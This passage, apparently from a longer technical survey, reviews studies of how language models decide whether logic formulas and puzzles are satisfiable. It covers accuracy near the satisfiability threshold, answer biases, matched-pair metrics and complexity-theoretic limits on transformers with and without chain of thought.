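A set of English sentences can also be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. For example, "All artists are musicians", "Some scholar is an artist" and "No scholar is a musician" cannot all be true. In *Natural Language Satisfiability*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested whether satisfiability is harder for models to judge when the grammar allows more complex logic. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier.

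They defined five kinds of sentence and found a threshold region for each by random sampling. They then took only problems from regions where between 35% and 65% of random problems are satisfiable, and balanced the two answers so that guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy of T5-large, a transformer with about 700 million parameters, after fine-tuning on 120,000 problems of one kind or on that many of each kind together:

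| Example of the most complex sentences allowed | Worst-case difficulty | Trained on one kind | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some non-artist is not a beekeeper | Like 2-SAT | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Every artist who is not a musician is a writer | Like 3-SAT | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Every carpenter admires some writer | Exponential time | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician | Exponential time | 75.1% | 83.3% |
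| Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him | At least as hard | 70.1% | 82.2% |

Accuracy fell by 18 points from the simplest kind of problem to the most complex when the model trained on each kind separately, but by less than 5 when it trained on all of them together. Logical complexity therefore mattered, but joint training removed much of its apparent effect. Madusanka and colleagues point out that the more complex problems also had longer texts, and that even problems from the threshold region may be easy.

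T5-large had not learned a general method for any of the five kinds of problem. Its accuracy on the simplest kind fell from 88% to between 71% and 75% when problems had more nouns and verbs than those in training, although there is a fast method for solving that kind.

The researchers also prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without fine-tuning them. Only GPT-4 did clearly better than guessing, and the kind of sentence affected accuracy much less than it did for the fine-tuned models. This smaller effect does not show that GPT-4 handled complex logic well, because accuracy that starts close to 50% has little room to fall, and the prompt asked for a verdict without written steps.

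### Why accuracy falls near the threshold

Hazra and colleagues suggest that models other than R1 relied on statistical cues, such as a large number of clauses, which stop being informative near the threshold. Some answers fit this explanation. In one, the model described how a solver would work, called the problem impractical to solve by hand, and answered that the formula was unsatisfiable, which is usually right for a long formula.

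But accuracy would also fall near the threshold if models did not rely on cues. Exact solvers need more steps there, and a model whose output limit allows only some of those steps will fail however well it reasons. Compounding errors would have the same effect, since a model that makes an error in 1% of steps completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. The shape of the accuracy curve is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

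The length of the answers is more informative. Hazra and colleagues allowed the four other models 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and these models wrote about the same amount whatever the length of the formula. They probably stopped searching long before they reached the limit, as GPT-4o did in the example above. R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning and wrote more as the density rose. Its answers stayed long well above the threshold, where formulas are easier for a solver, because it tried several approaches before accepting that a formula was unsatisfiable. The token limit could have cut some of these attempts short, but in the example R1 finished its answer and reached the wrong conclusion.

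Limits on running time or output length matter more for larger formulas. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 formulas with 50 variables, about 80% of its runs timed out. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) counted cut-off answers as wrong, so its accuracy scores don't distinguish unfinished answers from mistaken ones.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, found an extreme case in NVIDIA's reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra. It was always right on satisfiable formulas, but its accuracy was under 4% on random unsatisfiable formulas with a density of 6, where all 28 of its answers that contained a verdict had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The unsatisfiable formulas were easy for a solver, which reached a median of 11 contradictions on those with 24 variables. On grid puzzles, o1-preview wrote roughly 400 tokens per contradiction.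 At that rate, 11 contradictions would take about 4,400 tokens, so a more efficient search than Nemotron's would probably have fitted within the limit.

Some other formulas would exceed any ordinary token limit. Verma also built parity puzzles, in which every connection in a network is either on or off and every point requires an odd or an even number of its connections to be on. Each connection that is on is counted at two points, so the total across all points must be even, and the puzzle has no solution if an odd number of points require an odd count. On a ladder-shaped network, a solver can find this out by working from one end to the other. On a tangled network with about 60 connections, the median solver run met 5,550 contradictions, compared with 117 on a ladder. At 400 tokens per contradiction, the tangled network would take more than two million tokens.

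These puzzles separate a formula's difficulty for a solver from its clause density, which was nearly the same for both networks. If models found the same formulas hard as solvers do, they should have done worse on the tangled networks. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts from three models that do not write long chains of thought:

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
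|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable, density 3 | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Random, unsatisfiable, density 6 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Parity puzzle on a ladder | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Parity puzzle on a tangled network | 18 | 53 | 30 |

Two models did better on the ladders and one did much better on the tangled networks, but the average difference across the three was only 1.7 percentage points. Whether a formula was satisfiable mattered far more, at least for the two Llama models. (Mistral scored low in the first row mainly because it gave no verdict on 58% of those formulas.) But the test used only formulas with 12 to 30 variables. At 12 to 24 variables, the tangled networks caused only three to four times as many contradictions as the ladders, so the test could have missed an effect that appears at larger sizes.

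The way a formula was written sometimes mattered more than density or solver difficulty. Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in pigeonhole formulas, which doesn't change their logic. Llama 3.3 judged all five original formulas correctly but was right on only 7% of the rewritten versions. Its perfect score on the originals was therefore no evidence that it had worked through the clauses.

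Cues and early stopping explain the low scores of non-reasoning models better than output limits do. Both search errors and output limits lower the scores of reasoning models. Testers can separate these two causes by running the same formulas with several output limits and reporting unfinished answers separately. If accuracy still falls near the threshold when every answer is complete, the output limit is not the cause of that drop.

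The most recent leading model in these experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025, so they don't cover the leading models of the second half of 2026. Later studies mostly tested other systems. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (August 2026), for example, reported satisfiability failures in Llama and OLMo models. The low scores near the threshold therefore describe earlier models, and current ones may score higher.

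## Recognising that no solution exists

Several models in the previous section did much better on satisfiable formulas than on unsatisfiable ones. One reason may be that a solver needs to find only one working assignment to show that a formula is satisfiable, but must rule out every assignment to show that it is unsatisfiable. But a model that usually answers "satisfiable" will also do better on satisfiable formulas, even if it doesn't reason about them.

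### Evidence for each answer

Each assumption can double the number of cases a solver has to rule out before it can conclude that a formula has no solution. If the solver skips even one case, it has not proved that no solution exists, because that case could contain one.

A solver that finds an assignment can catch mistakes by checking it against every clause, but no similar check alerts a solver that has wrongly ruled out a case, as R1 did in the example described earlier.

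Tests often require a working assignment for a satisfiable formula but accept the answer "unsatisfiable" without a proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested logic problems in general more strictly by having models write proofs in a simple formal language and using a program to look for the first real error in each. Even the best of the 24 models did poorly on the hardest tasks, especially those with many interacting constraints. Models also often wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown them in isolation. A correct answer of "unsatisfiable" is therefore weak evidence that a model could prove it.

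### How a one-sided model can score well

Suppose that 90 out of 100 test formulas are satisfiable. A model that answers "satisfiable" every time scores 90%. The F1 score, a common alternative to accuracy, does not expose the problem. It combines precision (the share of "satisfiable" answers that are right) with recall (the share of satisfiable formulas that the model identifies):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

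Here precision is 0.9 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.95. Even on a test with equal numbers of both kinds, this model would have an F1 of 0.67.

Tests built from random formulas are skewed towards one answer unless the formulas' density is close to the threshold. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, a study of 12 models, Zhang and colleagues generated 320 random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. At 3.5, where almost every formula was satisfiable, most models scored close to 100%. At 5.0 and above, where almost none were, most scored close to zero because they kept answering "satisfiable". GPT-5 and o1 were the clear exceptions. Among the better models, o1 was the most inclined to answer "unsatisfiable".

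The bias also appears on formulas that don't require a long search. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Llama-3.3-70B answered "satisfiable" for 88.3% of unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas, which a solver can refute by following implications.

A model can be more likely to wrongly call a formula unsatisfiable when it resembles a well-known unsatisfiable one. Verma built 48 satisfiable formulas that resembled the pigeonhole problem, whose usual version has no solution. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly called 19% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of 48 random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. A second model showed almost no difference between the two kinds.

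### Formulas turned into stories

The same bias appears when the formulas are written as stories. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,100 puzzles generated from satisfiability formulas. GPT-4o invented a setting for each formula and gave each variable a meaning, such as "Alice performs in jazz". It then turned each clause into a condition, such as "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". The question was whether all the conditions could hold together.

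To catch translation errors, the researchers had a language model compare the conditions with the formula. They also had a model translate the story back into a formula, and discarded the puzzle if a solver got different answers for the two formulas. In a manual check of 100 examples, 97% of the clause translations were correct. One of the errors turned (not p or q) into "if not p, then q", which means (p or q).

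The table shows accuracy on the hardest puzzles, which have 31 to 50 clauses:

| Model | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 13.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| Average of 22 models | 67.3% | 39.3% |

GPT-4o's two scores add up to exactly 100%. If it always gave a verdict, it answered "satisfiable" for 81.1% of both the satisfiable and the unsatisfiable puzzles. Its answers were therefore unrelated to whether a puzzle had a solution, and its high score in the first column came entirely from its bias towards answering "satisfiable".

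Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the longer search that unsatisfiable puzzles may require. That may be true for models that can tell satisfiable puzzles from unsatisfiable ones, but it cannot explain GPT-4o's scores. The abstract of the published version, however, lists "satisfiability bias" among the systematic errors.

o4-mini distinguished unsatisfiable puzzles from satisfiable ones far better than chance, answering "unsatisfiable" for 65% of the unsatisfiable puzzles and at most 9% of the satisfiable ones. The researchers also describe its 65.0% as close to the random baseline of 50%, but a guesser's score on unsatisfiable puzzles depends on how often it guesses "unsatisfiable". R1 did about as well overall, but a larger share of its errors were on satisfiable puzzles.

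Some unsatisfiable puzzles may not need a search. Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with a four-clause formula in which two clauses each contain a single literal. Unit propagation alone leads to the contradiction.

### Correct verdicts without a solution

Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the reasoning behind correct verdicts was sound. For satisfiable puzzles, GPT-4o extracted the assignment from the model's text and tested that assignment on every clause. For unsatisfiable ones, it compared the model's explanation with a small set of clauses that a solver had found to be contradictory.

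| Model | Satisfiable: correct verdict | Also a valid assignment | Unsatisfiable: correct verdict | Also a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0% | 46.1% | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| o4-mini | 95.0% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

According to the judge, 44% of Claude's correct "satisfiable" verdicts came without a valid assignment, while only 8% of its correct "unsatisfiable" verdicts lacked a sound explanation. Many of the "satisfiable" verdicts may therefore have been guesses.

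The check on assignments was stricter, however, because a single wrong value could invalidate an assignment, while an explanation only had to reflect the cause of the contradiction. In a manual review, the judge was right in 93% of cases, and its main error was to reject valid solutions because it had overlooked part of the assignment. The true gap between the two kinds of verdict is therefore probably smaller than the measured one.

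### Pairs that differ in one place

To test models more fairly, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, so that a model would gain no advantage by preferring one answer or judging by the number of clauses.

They started with unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas at densities between 3.5 and 4.0, where most large random formulas are satisfiable, so density was a misleading cue. To make a satisfiable partner for each formula, they tried up to three kinds of edit in a fixed order: negating an entry or removing its negation, replacing an entry's variable with another, and deleting a clause. They stopped as soon as the solver MiniSat found a working assignment. The test had 70 pairs for each number of variables.

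The four-clause formula can serve as one half of such a pair:

| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable |
|---|---|
| (a or b) | (a or b) |
| (a or not b) | (a or not b) |
| (not a or c) | (not a or c) |
| (not a or **not c**) | (not a or **c**) |

Flipping the last entry makes the fourth clause a copy of the third. The new formula holds when a and c are true, whatever the value of b. In a formula with a hundred clauses, a change like this would be hard to notice and would not by itself show whether a solution exists.

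The satisfiable partner is also hard to satisfy by guessing. Any assignment that satisfies the unchanged clauses must violate the original version of the edited clause, or the original formula would have been satisfiable. In the example, this forces both a and c to be true. In a 3-SAT pair, it fixes three variables, so at most one in eight assignments can satisfy the formula, and the other clauses usually rule out most of those.

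### The accurate differentiation rate

The accurate differentiation rate, or ADR, is the share of pairs in which a model judges both formulas correctly. Let r_S be the share of satisfiable formulas judged correctly and r_U the share of unsatisfiable ones. Accuracy is their average, (r_S + r_U)/2, and ADR lies between two limits:

max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U).

The upper limit holds because a pair counts only if both answers are right. The lower limit is reached when every error falls in a different pair. The model errs on a share 1 − r_S of the satisfiable formulas and 1 − r_U of the unsatisfiable ones, so in that case a share 2 − r_S − r_U of the pairs contains an error and the remaining r_S + r_U − 1 is fully correct.

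For example, if r_S is 1.0 and r_U is 0.6, accuracy is 0.8. The lower and upper limits on ADR are both 0.6, so ADR is 0.6. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 0.5 and an ADR of zero.

A model can score above zero on ADR by guessing. If it answers "satisfiable" at random with probability q, it gets both formulas in a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.20 when q is 0.72. An ADR of 0.2 is therefore no evidence that a model can tell the formulas apart.

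A drop from accuracy to ADR also does not necessarily indicate a hidden weakness. In a separate test on graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 scored 0.77 on accuracy and 0.60 on ADR, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that accuracy had overstated its reasoning ability. Their figures imply an r_S of 0.76 and an r_U of 0.78. If errors on the two halves of a pair were independent, ADR would be 0.76 × 0.78, or 0.59, so the lower score is what one would expect from a stricter scoring rule. The pairs are useful mainly because they remove cues such as density and reveal a one-sided bias.

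### Results at 25 and 50 variables

On the smallest 3-SAT formulas, ADR was close to 1 for the better models, but it fell as the number of variables grew. By 25 variables, models without long chains of thought were typically below 0.2, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5 still scored 0.79 (95% Wilson interval about 0.68 to 0.87, from 70 pairs), well above chance.

GPT-5's score fell to 0.35 at 50 variables, but this figure is much less certain because only about 20% of the runs finished. If unfinished runs had counted as errors, ADR could not have exceeded 0.20, so the 0.35 must describe only the pairs that GPT-5 completed. Assuming the test again had 70 pairs, GPT-5 completed at most about 14. Five correct pairs out of 14 would give an interval from 0.16 to 0.61, which includes the chance level. The completed pairs may also have been easier than the rest.

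The decline from 0.79 to 0.35 therefore reflects both wrong answers and a change in which formulas GPT-5 answered. The model was unreliable at 50 variables under the study's time limit, but this result doesn't establish how well it would have done with enough time to finish.

GPT-5's ADR stayed high on 2-SAT pairs, even at 50 variables, the largest size tested. These formulas also have an enormous number of possible assignments, but the fast method for 2-SAT avoids searching through them. GPT-5 could therefore recognise that some formulas had no solution. It had difficulty on 3-SAT, where proving this may require working through many cases.

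Claude Opus 4 failed on 2-SAT too. Beyond 10 variables it got almost no pairs right, because it rarely answered "unsatisfiable". The long search that 3-SAT can require does not explain this failure.

### Looking for contradictions

Models may miss contradictions because they look for a solution instead. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, written reasoning that ended in a false "satisfiable" contained more checking of candidate assignments and less searching for contradictions than reasoning that correctly found a formula unsatisfiable. Llama3-70B gave a false "satisfiable" in 80% of its completed answers to unsatisfiable formulas of moderate difficulty.

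The researchers then retested Llama3-70B on a set of unsatisfiable formulas, 52 of which it had wrongly called satisfiable. When prompted only to try again carefully, the model corrected 6 of the 52 answers. It corrected 44 when prompted to split the problem into cases, work out the consequences of each and look for contradictions, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 13.3% to 85.0%.

The model could evidently produce the right verdict much more often than it did by default. But every formula in this experiment was unsatisfiable, so a prompt that merely encouraged the answer "unsatisfiable" would also have raised the score. The model did devote more of its sentences to searching for contradictions (11.0%, up from 6.6%), which suggests that it changed its method to some extent. The prompt was also longer and more detailed than the simple retry prompt. Running both prompts on matched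 pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas would distinguish better reasoning from a new bias, because a shift toward "unsatisfiable" would then lose as many correct answers as it gained.

### The same problem as a network or a packing puzzle

A model that has worked out why a formula is unsatisfiable should give the same answer when the problem is written in another form. Zhang and colleagues translated their paired formulas into two other problems with matching answers.

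The vertex cover problem is to choose at most k points in a network so that every connection has at least one chosen end. The textbook translation of a formula into this problem represents each variable by two connected points, one for true and one for false. Each clause becomes a triangle, and each corner is connected to the point for its matching entry. The formula is satisfiable exactly when a cover of at most k points exists. The packing problem is to fit objects into a space under placement rules that mirror the clauses.

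| | Vertex cover | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as on the formula | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| When verdicts differed, the formula verdict was right | 73% | 53% |
| When verdicts differed, the translated verdict was right | 27% | 47% |

These percentages pool the answers of all the models. Zhang and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that models use stable decision rules across forms. But bias alone could produce it, since a model that always answered "satisfiable" would always agree with itself. Two independent guesses that are each "satisfiable" with probability q agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². For q between 0.86 and 0.89, this gives the agreement rates in the table.

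Exactly one of two opposite verdicts is right, so the disagreements in the table imply that accuracy on formulas was about 11 percentage points higher than on vertex cover, but only about 1 point higher than on packing. The gap between formulas and vertex cover was much larger for GPT-5, which had little of the bias. Its ADR at 25 variables was 0.79 on formulas and about 0.27 on vertex cover, close to what a coin flip would give.

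GPT-5 may have failed on the translated problems because they are much longer. Under the textbook translation, a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses becomes a network of 320 points and 565 connections, and the solver has to choose 205 points. Another possible explanation is that the network hides the clauses that made the original easier to search. The failure therefore does not show that GPT-5 relied on the wording of the formulas. A test that compared formulas and networks of similar size would help to separate these explanations.

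Zhang and colleagues also argue that performance on satisfiability sets a rough upper limit for other tasks that involve the same constraints. This holds when a program translates a task into a formula and a model solves the formula. It need not hold when a model works on the task directly, because the original task may have a structure that allows a shortcut, as the pigeon problems described earlier do.

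### Effects of the prompt

Zhang and colleagues' prompt may have lowered some scores. They asked for a step-by-step method, but then told models to output only the verdict, the number of assumptions and the number of backtracks, "with no extra explanation". If the verdict was satisfiable, models also had to give values for all variables.

A reasoning model can work through the formula in its hidden chain of thought before giving this output, but the instruction may lead a model without one to answer at once, so part of the gap between reasoning models and others may come from the prompt. The requested counts were of little use because they did not rise near the threshold as a solver's do, and the researchers left them out of their assessment.

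Matched pairs also don't control for every difference in difficulty. Two unsatisfiable formulas of equal length may need proofs of very different lengths. *Beyond Clause Count* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) found that models had more trouble with some families of parity formulas than with others, even when the number of clauses was the same. Verma found no consistent effect of this kind on verdicts, so it is still unclear how much proof length matters for language models.

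### Results from newer models

The matched-pair study included no leading model newer than GPT-5. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 329 problems, such as colouring the points of a network or scheduling groups of golfers. For each problem, a model had to give a solution or state that none exists. Of the 329 problems, 228 have a solution.

The table below counts a verdict as correct even if the model's solution was wrong. The percentages for solvable problems follow from the totals that Pati and colleagues report.

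| Model, without tools | Correct verdict, solvable | Correct verdict, unsolvable | Wrong verdicts | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 77% | 10 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65% | 38% | 12 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 17% | 75 | 16 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57% | 93% | 101 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27% | 95% | 172 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely gave a wrong verdict. More often, they reached the length limit before answering, and they also submitted solutions that broke a constraint. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38% on unsolvable problems, mostly because it gave no answer. It gave only 12 wrong verdicts on the whole test, so a bias toward "solvable" can explain few of these failures.

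Claude Sonnet 4.6, run without extended reasoning, had a strong bias toward "solvable". Grok 4.20 and gpt-oss-120b tended toward "unsolvable", and almost all of their wrong verdicts were on problems that had a solution. This tendency helped the score of gpt-oss-120b, whose answers averaged only about 500 tokens. It scored 39.5% on the test, while a model that always answered "unsolvable" would have scored 30.7% without solving anything.

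The bias toward "satisfiable" is therefore common among older models and models that answer quickly, but not all language models have it. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of six leading models had failed.

When models could run Python programs with access to a satisfiability solver, GPT-5.5's accuracy on unsolvable problems rose from 77% to 95%. The solver could rule out the possible cases, so the model mainly had to translate the constraints correctly.

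## What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

Showing that a formula has no solution can take many steps that depend on one another, and a transformer that must answer without writing them out can fit only a limited number into its layers. A chain of thought allows more steps but makes the text longer. Theorists have worked out how much this helps with each kind of puzzle, but their theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal weights, which training may never produce.

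### Dependent steps in a single pass

Each layer of a transformer processes every word of the prompt at once. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a small network then processes it. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a 32-layer model has 32 stages in which one result can build on another, however long the prompt is.

However, a model can follow a chain that has more links than the model has stages. Suppose nine people differ in height and the clues compare only neighbours in the order. One stage can join each clue to the next, which compares everyone two places apart. The next stage joins those comparisons to cover four places, and a third covers eight. Three stages therefore link the tallest person to the shortest, while chaining one clue at a time takes seven inferences.

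*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how far this growth extends in a real transformer. In its construction, 32 layers are enough to decide whether two points are connected in any network of up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion points. Since 128 is 2⁷ and 2.1 billion is about 2³¹, the 48 extra layers allow 24 more doublings, or one for every two layers. Widening the layers is a poor substitute for adding more, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of the prompt's length.

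The limits are much tighter for a transformer with only one layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that states who Frédéric Chopin's father was and when the father was born, then asks for the birthday of Chopin's father. The layer has to find the father and then look up his birthday.

Suppose the prompt contains n facts of each type, and the answer to the second look-up is one of n possibilities. A list of all n answers holds n log₂ n bits of information. A layer with H heads, each passing on d numbers and a scaling factor at p bits of precision, can carry at most H(d + 1)p bits of that list to the place where the answer appears. If this is less than n log₂ n, some different lists produce the same signal, and the layer must get some questions wrong. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits of precision,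 the capacity is 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies only when n exceeds about 5,300.

A second layer can use the first layer's result, so this limit does not directly apply to models with more than one layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) studies longer chains of look-ups in models with several layers. But for two layers of the size just described, its construction needs prompts of more than 10⁴⁸ tokens.

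### Five classes of problems

To describe what happens as prompts grow without limit, theorists sort problems into complexity classes according to the resources that solving them takes. Five classes cover the puzzles in question:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if their gates can count inputs and their size grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Checking one assignment against a formula is in TC⁰, because the clauses can be checked all at once.
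- **L**, or logarithmic space, contains the problems that a program can solve while remembering only a few positions in the input. Following an ordering from neighbour to neighbour is in L.
- **NL** also lets the program guess which way to go at each fork, as long as some series of guesses leads to the answer. 2-SAT is in NL, because a program can guess the route by which a variable leads to its own negation and back.
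- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Working out what follows from Horn rules, such as "if p and q, then r", is in P.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP.

Each class contains the ones before it. Most theorists believe all five are different, but no one had proved this when the papers discussed here appeared. Many of the limits therefore depend on that assumption.

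*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) showed that everything a transformer can compute in a single pass lies in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows only logarithmically with the prompt's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision than any practical model uses.

Some problems are complete for their class, which means that every other problem in the class can be translated into them. A single-pass transformer that solved such a problem at every size would therefore bring the whole class down to TC⁰:

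| Problem | Complete for | One pass can solve every case only if |
|---|---|---|
| Are two points in an undirected network connected? | L | TC⁰ = L |
| 2-SAT | NL | TC⁰ = NL |
| Horn rules | P | TC⁰ = P |
| 3-SAT | NP | TC⁰ = NP |

Hazra and colleagues give the condition for 2-SAT as L = NL. The equality in the table would imply this condition, because L lies between TC⁰ and NL.

The complexity classes do not match the usual puzzle labels. An ordering puzzle whose clues form a single chain is in L. If the clues branch, so that one person is taller than several others, the puzzle becomes a search for a route through a directed network, which is NL-complete, like 2-SAT. Deduction with one-condition rules is also a route search, while deduction with two-condition rules can be as hard as any problem in P. For a model that answers in one pass, the important boundary is therefore between checking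 a given assignment and almost everything else, not between deduction and satisfiability.

### What written steps add

A model runs through all its layers again for each token of a chain of thought, so a 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens has up to 3,200 sequential stages of computation instead of 32.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what this adds for a prompt of length n:

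| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems in L |
| In proportion to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and some harder problems |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results assume a small change to how the network rescales its numbers and an idealised form of attention in which each head spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions. The limits hold without these assumptions. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), later work tightened the bound in the second row by showing that a transformer with a logarithmic number of steps still cannot compute anything outside TC⁰.

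A chain whose length is polynomial in the prompt's length is therefore enough for orderings, 2-SAT and Horn rules. If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, any transformer that solves 3-SAT must sometimes write a chain that grows faster than any polynomial in the formula's length.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers can solve more problems when allowed even slightly more steps. If the limit is r(n) steps, where n is the input length and r(n) is at least n, then raising it to r(n)^(1+ε) makes more problems solvable for every ε above zero. For example, transformers can solve some problems in n^1.01 steps that they can't solve in n steps.

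Le and colleagues start their proof from the fact that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Transformers and ordinary computers can simulate each other, but only inefficiently, so this argument only shows that transformers can do more with r(n)⁹ steps than with r(n). To show that a smaller increase also helps, they add meaningless symbols to the input. A longer input allows more steps, so if a small increase never helped, neither would the next one, and so on up to r(n)⁹, which would contradict the first result. The theorem does not identify an everyday puzzle that needs the extra steps.

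### How many steps particular problems need

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, found minimum chain-of-thought lengths for particular problems. One of these problems is parity, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. They proved that any chain of thought for parity must grow at least in proportion to the string's length.

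The proof fixes some of the input so that every attention head attends to the fixed part. If the chain is too short, the fixed part determines every token the model writes, including its answer, even though many other bits can still change. Flipping any one of those bits changes the parity, so the model must be wrong on some strings.

Deciding whether one point in a directed network can reach another takes a minimum number of reasoning tokens proportional to E log V, where E is the number of links and V the number of points. An ordering puzzle with branching clues is a problem of this kind, so doubling the clues can roughly double the reasoning it needs. The theorem gives the rate of growth but not the number of tokens a particular puzzle needs.

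These results do not assume any unproven difference between complexity classes, but they describe the worst case and assume that each attention head attends to exactly one position. Real heads can combine information from many positions, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether this would allow much shorter chains of thought that a model could also learn.

Their experiments agree with the theory at small sizes. Transformers trained to write a full search solved networks of 5 to 35 points perfectly, while those trained to answer directly did no better than guessing except on very small networks. For parity, the models still succeeded when the training examples showed only every second or third step, but failed when the examples left out many more. A row of dots in place of the steps helped much less than the steps themselves, so most of the gain comes from the intermediate results in the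 text rather than the extra time.

### A transformer built to solve 3-SAT

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) specifies the weights of a transformer that solves 3-SAT by writing out a search. The transformer has seven layers with five attention heads each, and its search follows the steps of DPLL, the standard solver procedure.

The network represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones, with one place for every variable and one for every negated variable. A similar list for the current assignment has a 1 wherever an entry is not yet false. Multiplying the two lists place by place and adding up the results gives the number of entries in the clause that could still be true. These are the numbers for the four-clause formula from the first section:

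| Clause | After setting a to true | After also setting c to true |
|---|---|---|
| (a or b) | 2 | 2 |
| (a or not b) | 2 | 2 |
| (not a or c) | 1 | 1 |
| (not a or not c) | 1 | 0 |

A zero means the clause has failed. A one means the last remaining entry must be made true, unless the assignment already makes it true. When only a has a value, the table yields both c and (not c) as forced values. The model writes one of them, say c, and the next pass finds the conflict.

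An attention head can find failed clauses without going through the clauses one by one. It scores every earlier position and, in the idealised version, takes information only from the positions with the highest score. Pan and colleagues set a clause's score to the negative of its number of remaining entries, and give the start of the text a fixed score of −0.5. A failed clause has no remaining entries, so it scores 0 and the head attends to it. If no clause has failed, every clause scores −1 or less, so the head attends to the start of the text instead. The next layers can then distinguish the two cases.

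To find forced values, another head uses a score of −1.5 for the start of the text. If no clause has failed, the head attends to the clauses with exactly one remaining entry, and a small network removes the values already in the assignment. Because each head compares all clauses at once, adding clauses to a formula does not raise the limit on written steps.

The model uses the text it writes as memory. It puts a marker before each value it assumes, but not before values it deduces. After a conflict, it writes a backtrack marker, copies the values that came before the last assumption, and adds the opposite of the assumed value. It then uses only the values after the latest backtrack marker. If a conflict appears when no assumption is left to reverse, the formula is unsatisfiable.

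For the four-clause formula, the whole trace could read: assume, a, c, backtrack, not a, b, unsatisfiable. The first two symbols record the assumption, and the other five correspond to the five dependent steps counted in the first section. Values written before the latest backtrack marker no longer count, so this format also prevents R1's mistake of using a value of x₃ that it should have discarded.

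With p variables, the trace has at most p × 2^(p+1) symbols, or about 42 million for 20 variables. On the formulas that Pan and colleagues tested, which had 4 to 20 variables, the traces stayed below 8p × 2^(0.08p) symbols, or about 485 for 20 variables. Unit propagation had removed most of the search, but this smaller bound also grows exponentially with p.

The construction is "non-uniform", meaning there is a separate network for each maximum number of variables and clauses. More variables require longer lists and therefore wider layers. They also require more exact attention, because a real attention head always gives a little weight to the wrong positions. When Pan and colleagues made the attention less exact, accuracy fell, especially for formulas with more variables.

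Parts of the proof are only sketched, and the worked example in the appendix ends with an assignment that violates one of the clauses. Stronger evidence comes from a program Pan and colleagues wrote to turn the description into weights. They built a network that handles up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, and it gave the right verdict on every formula in 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas each. All the formulas were close to the satisfiability threshold, and a third of the sets consisted of pairs of formulas that differed in a single entry.

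### Training on search traces

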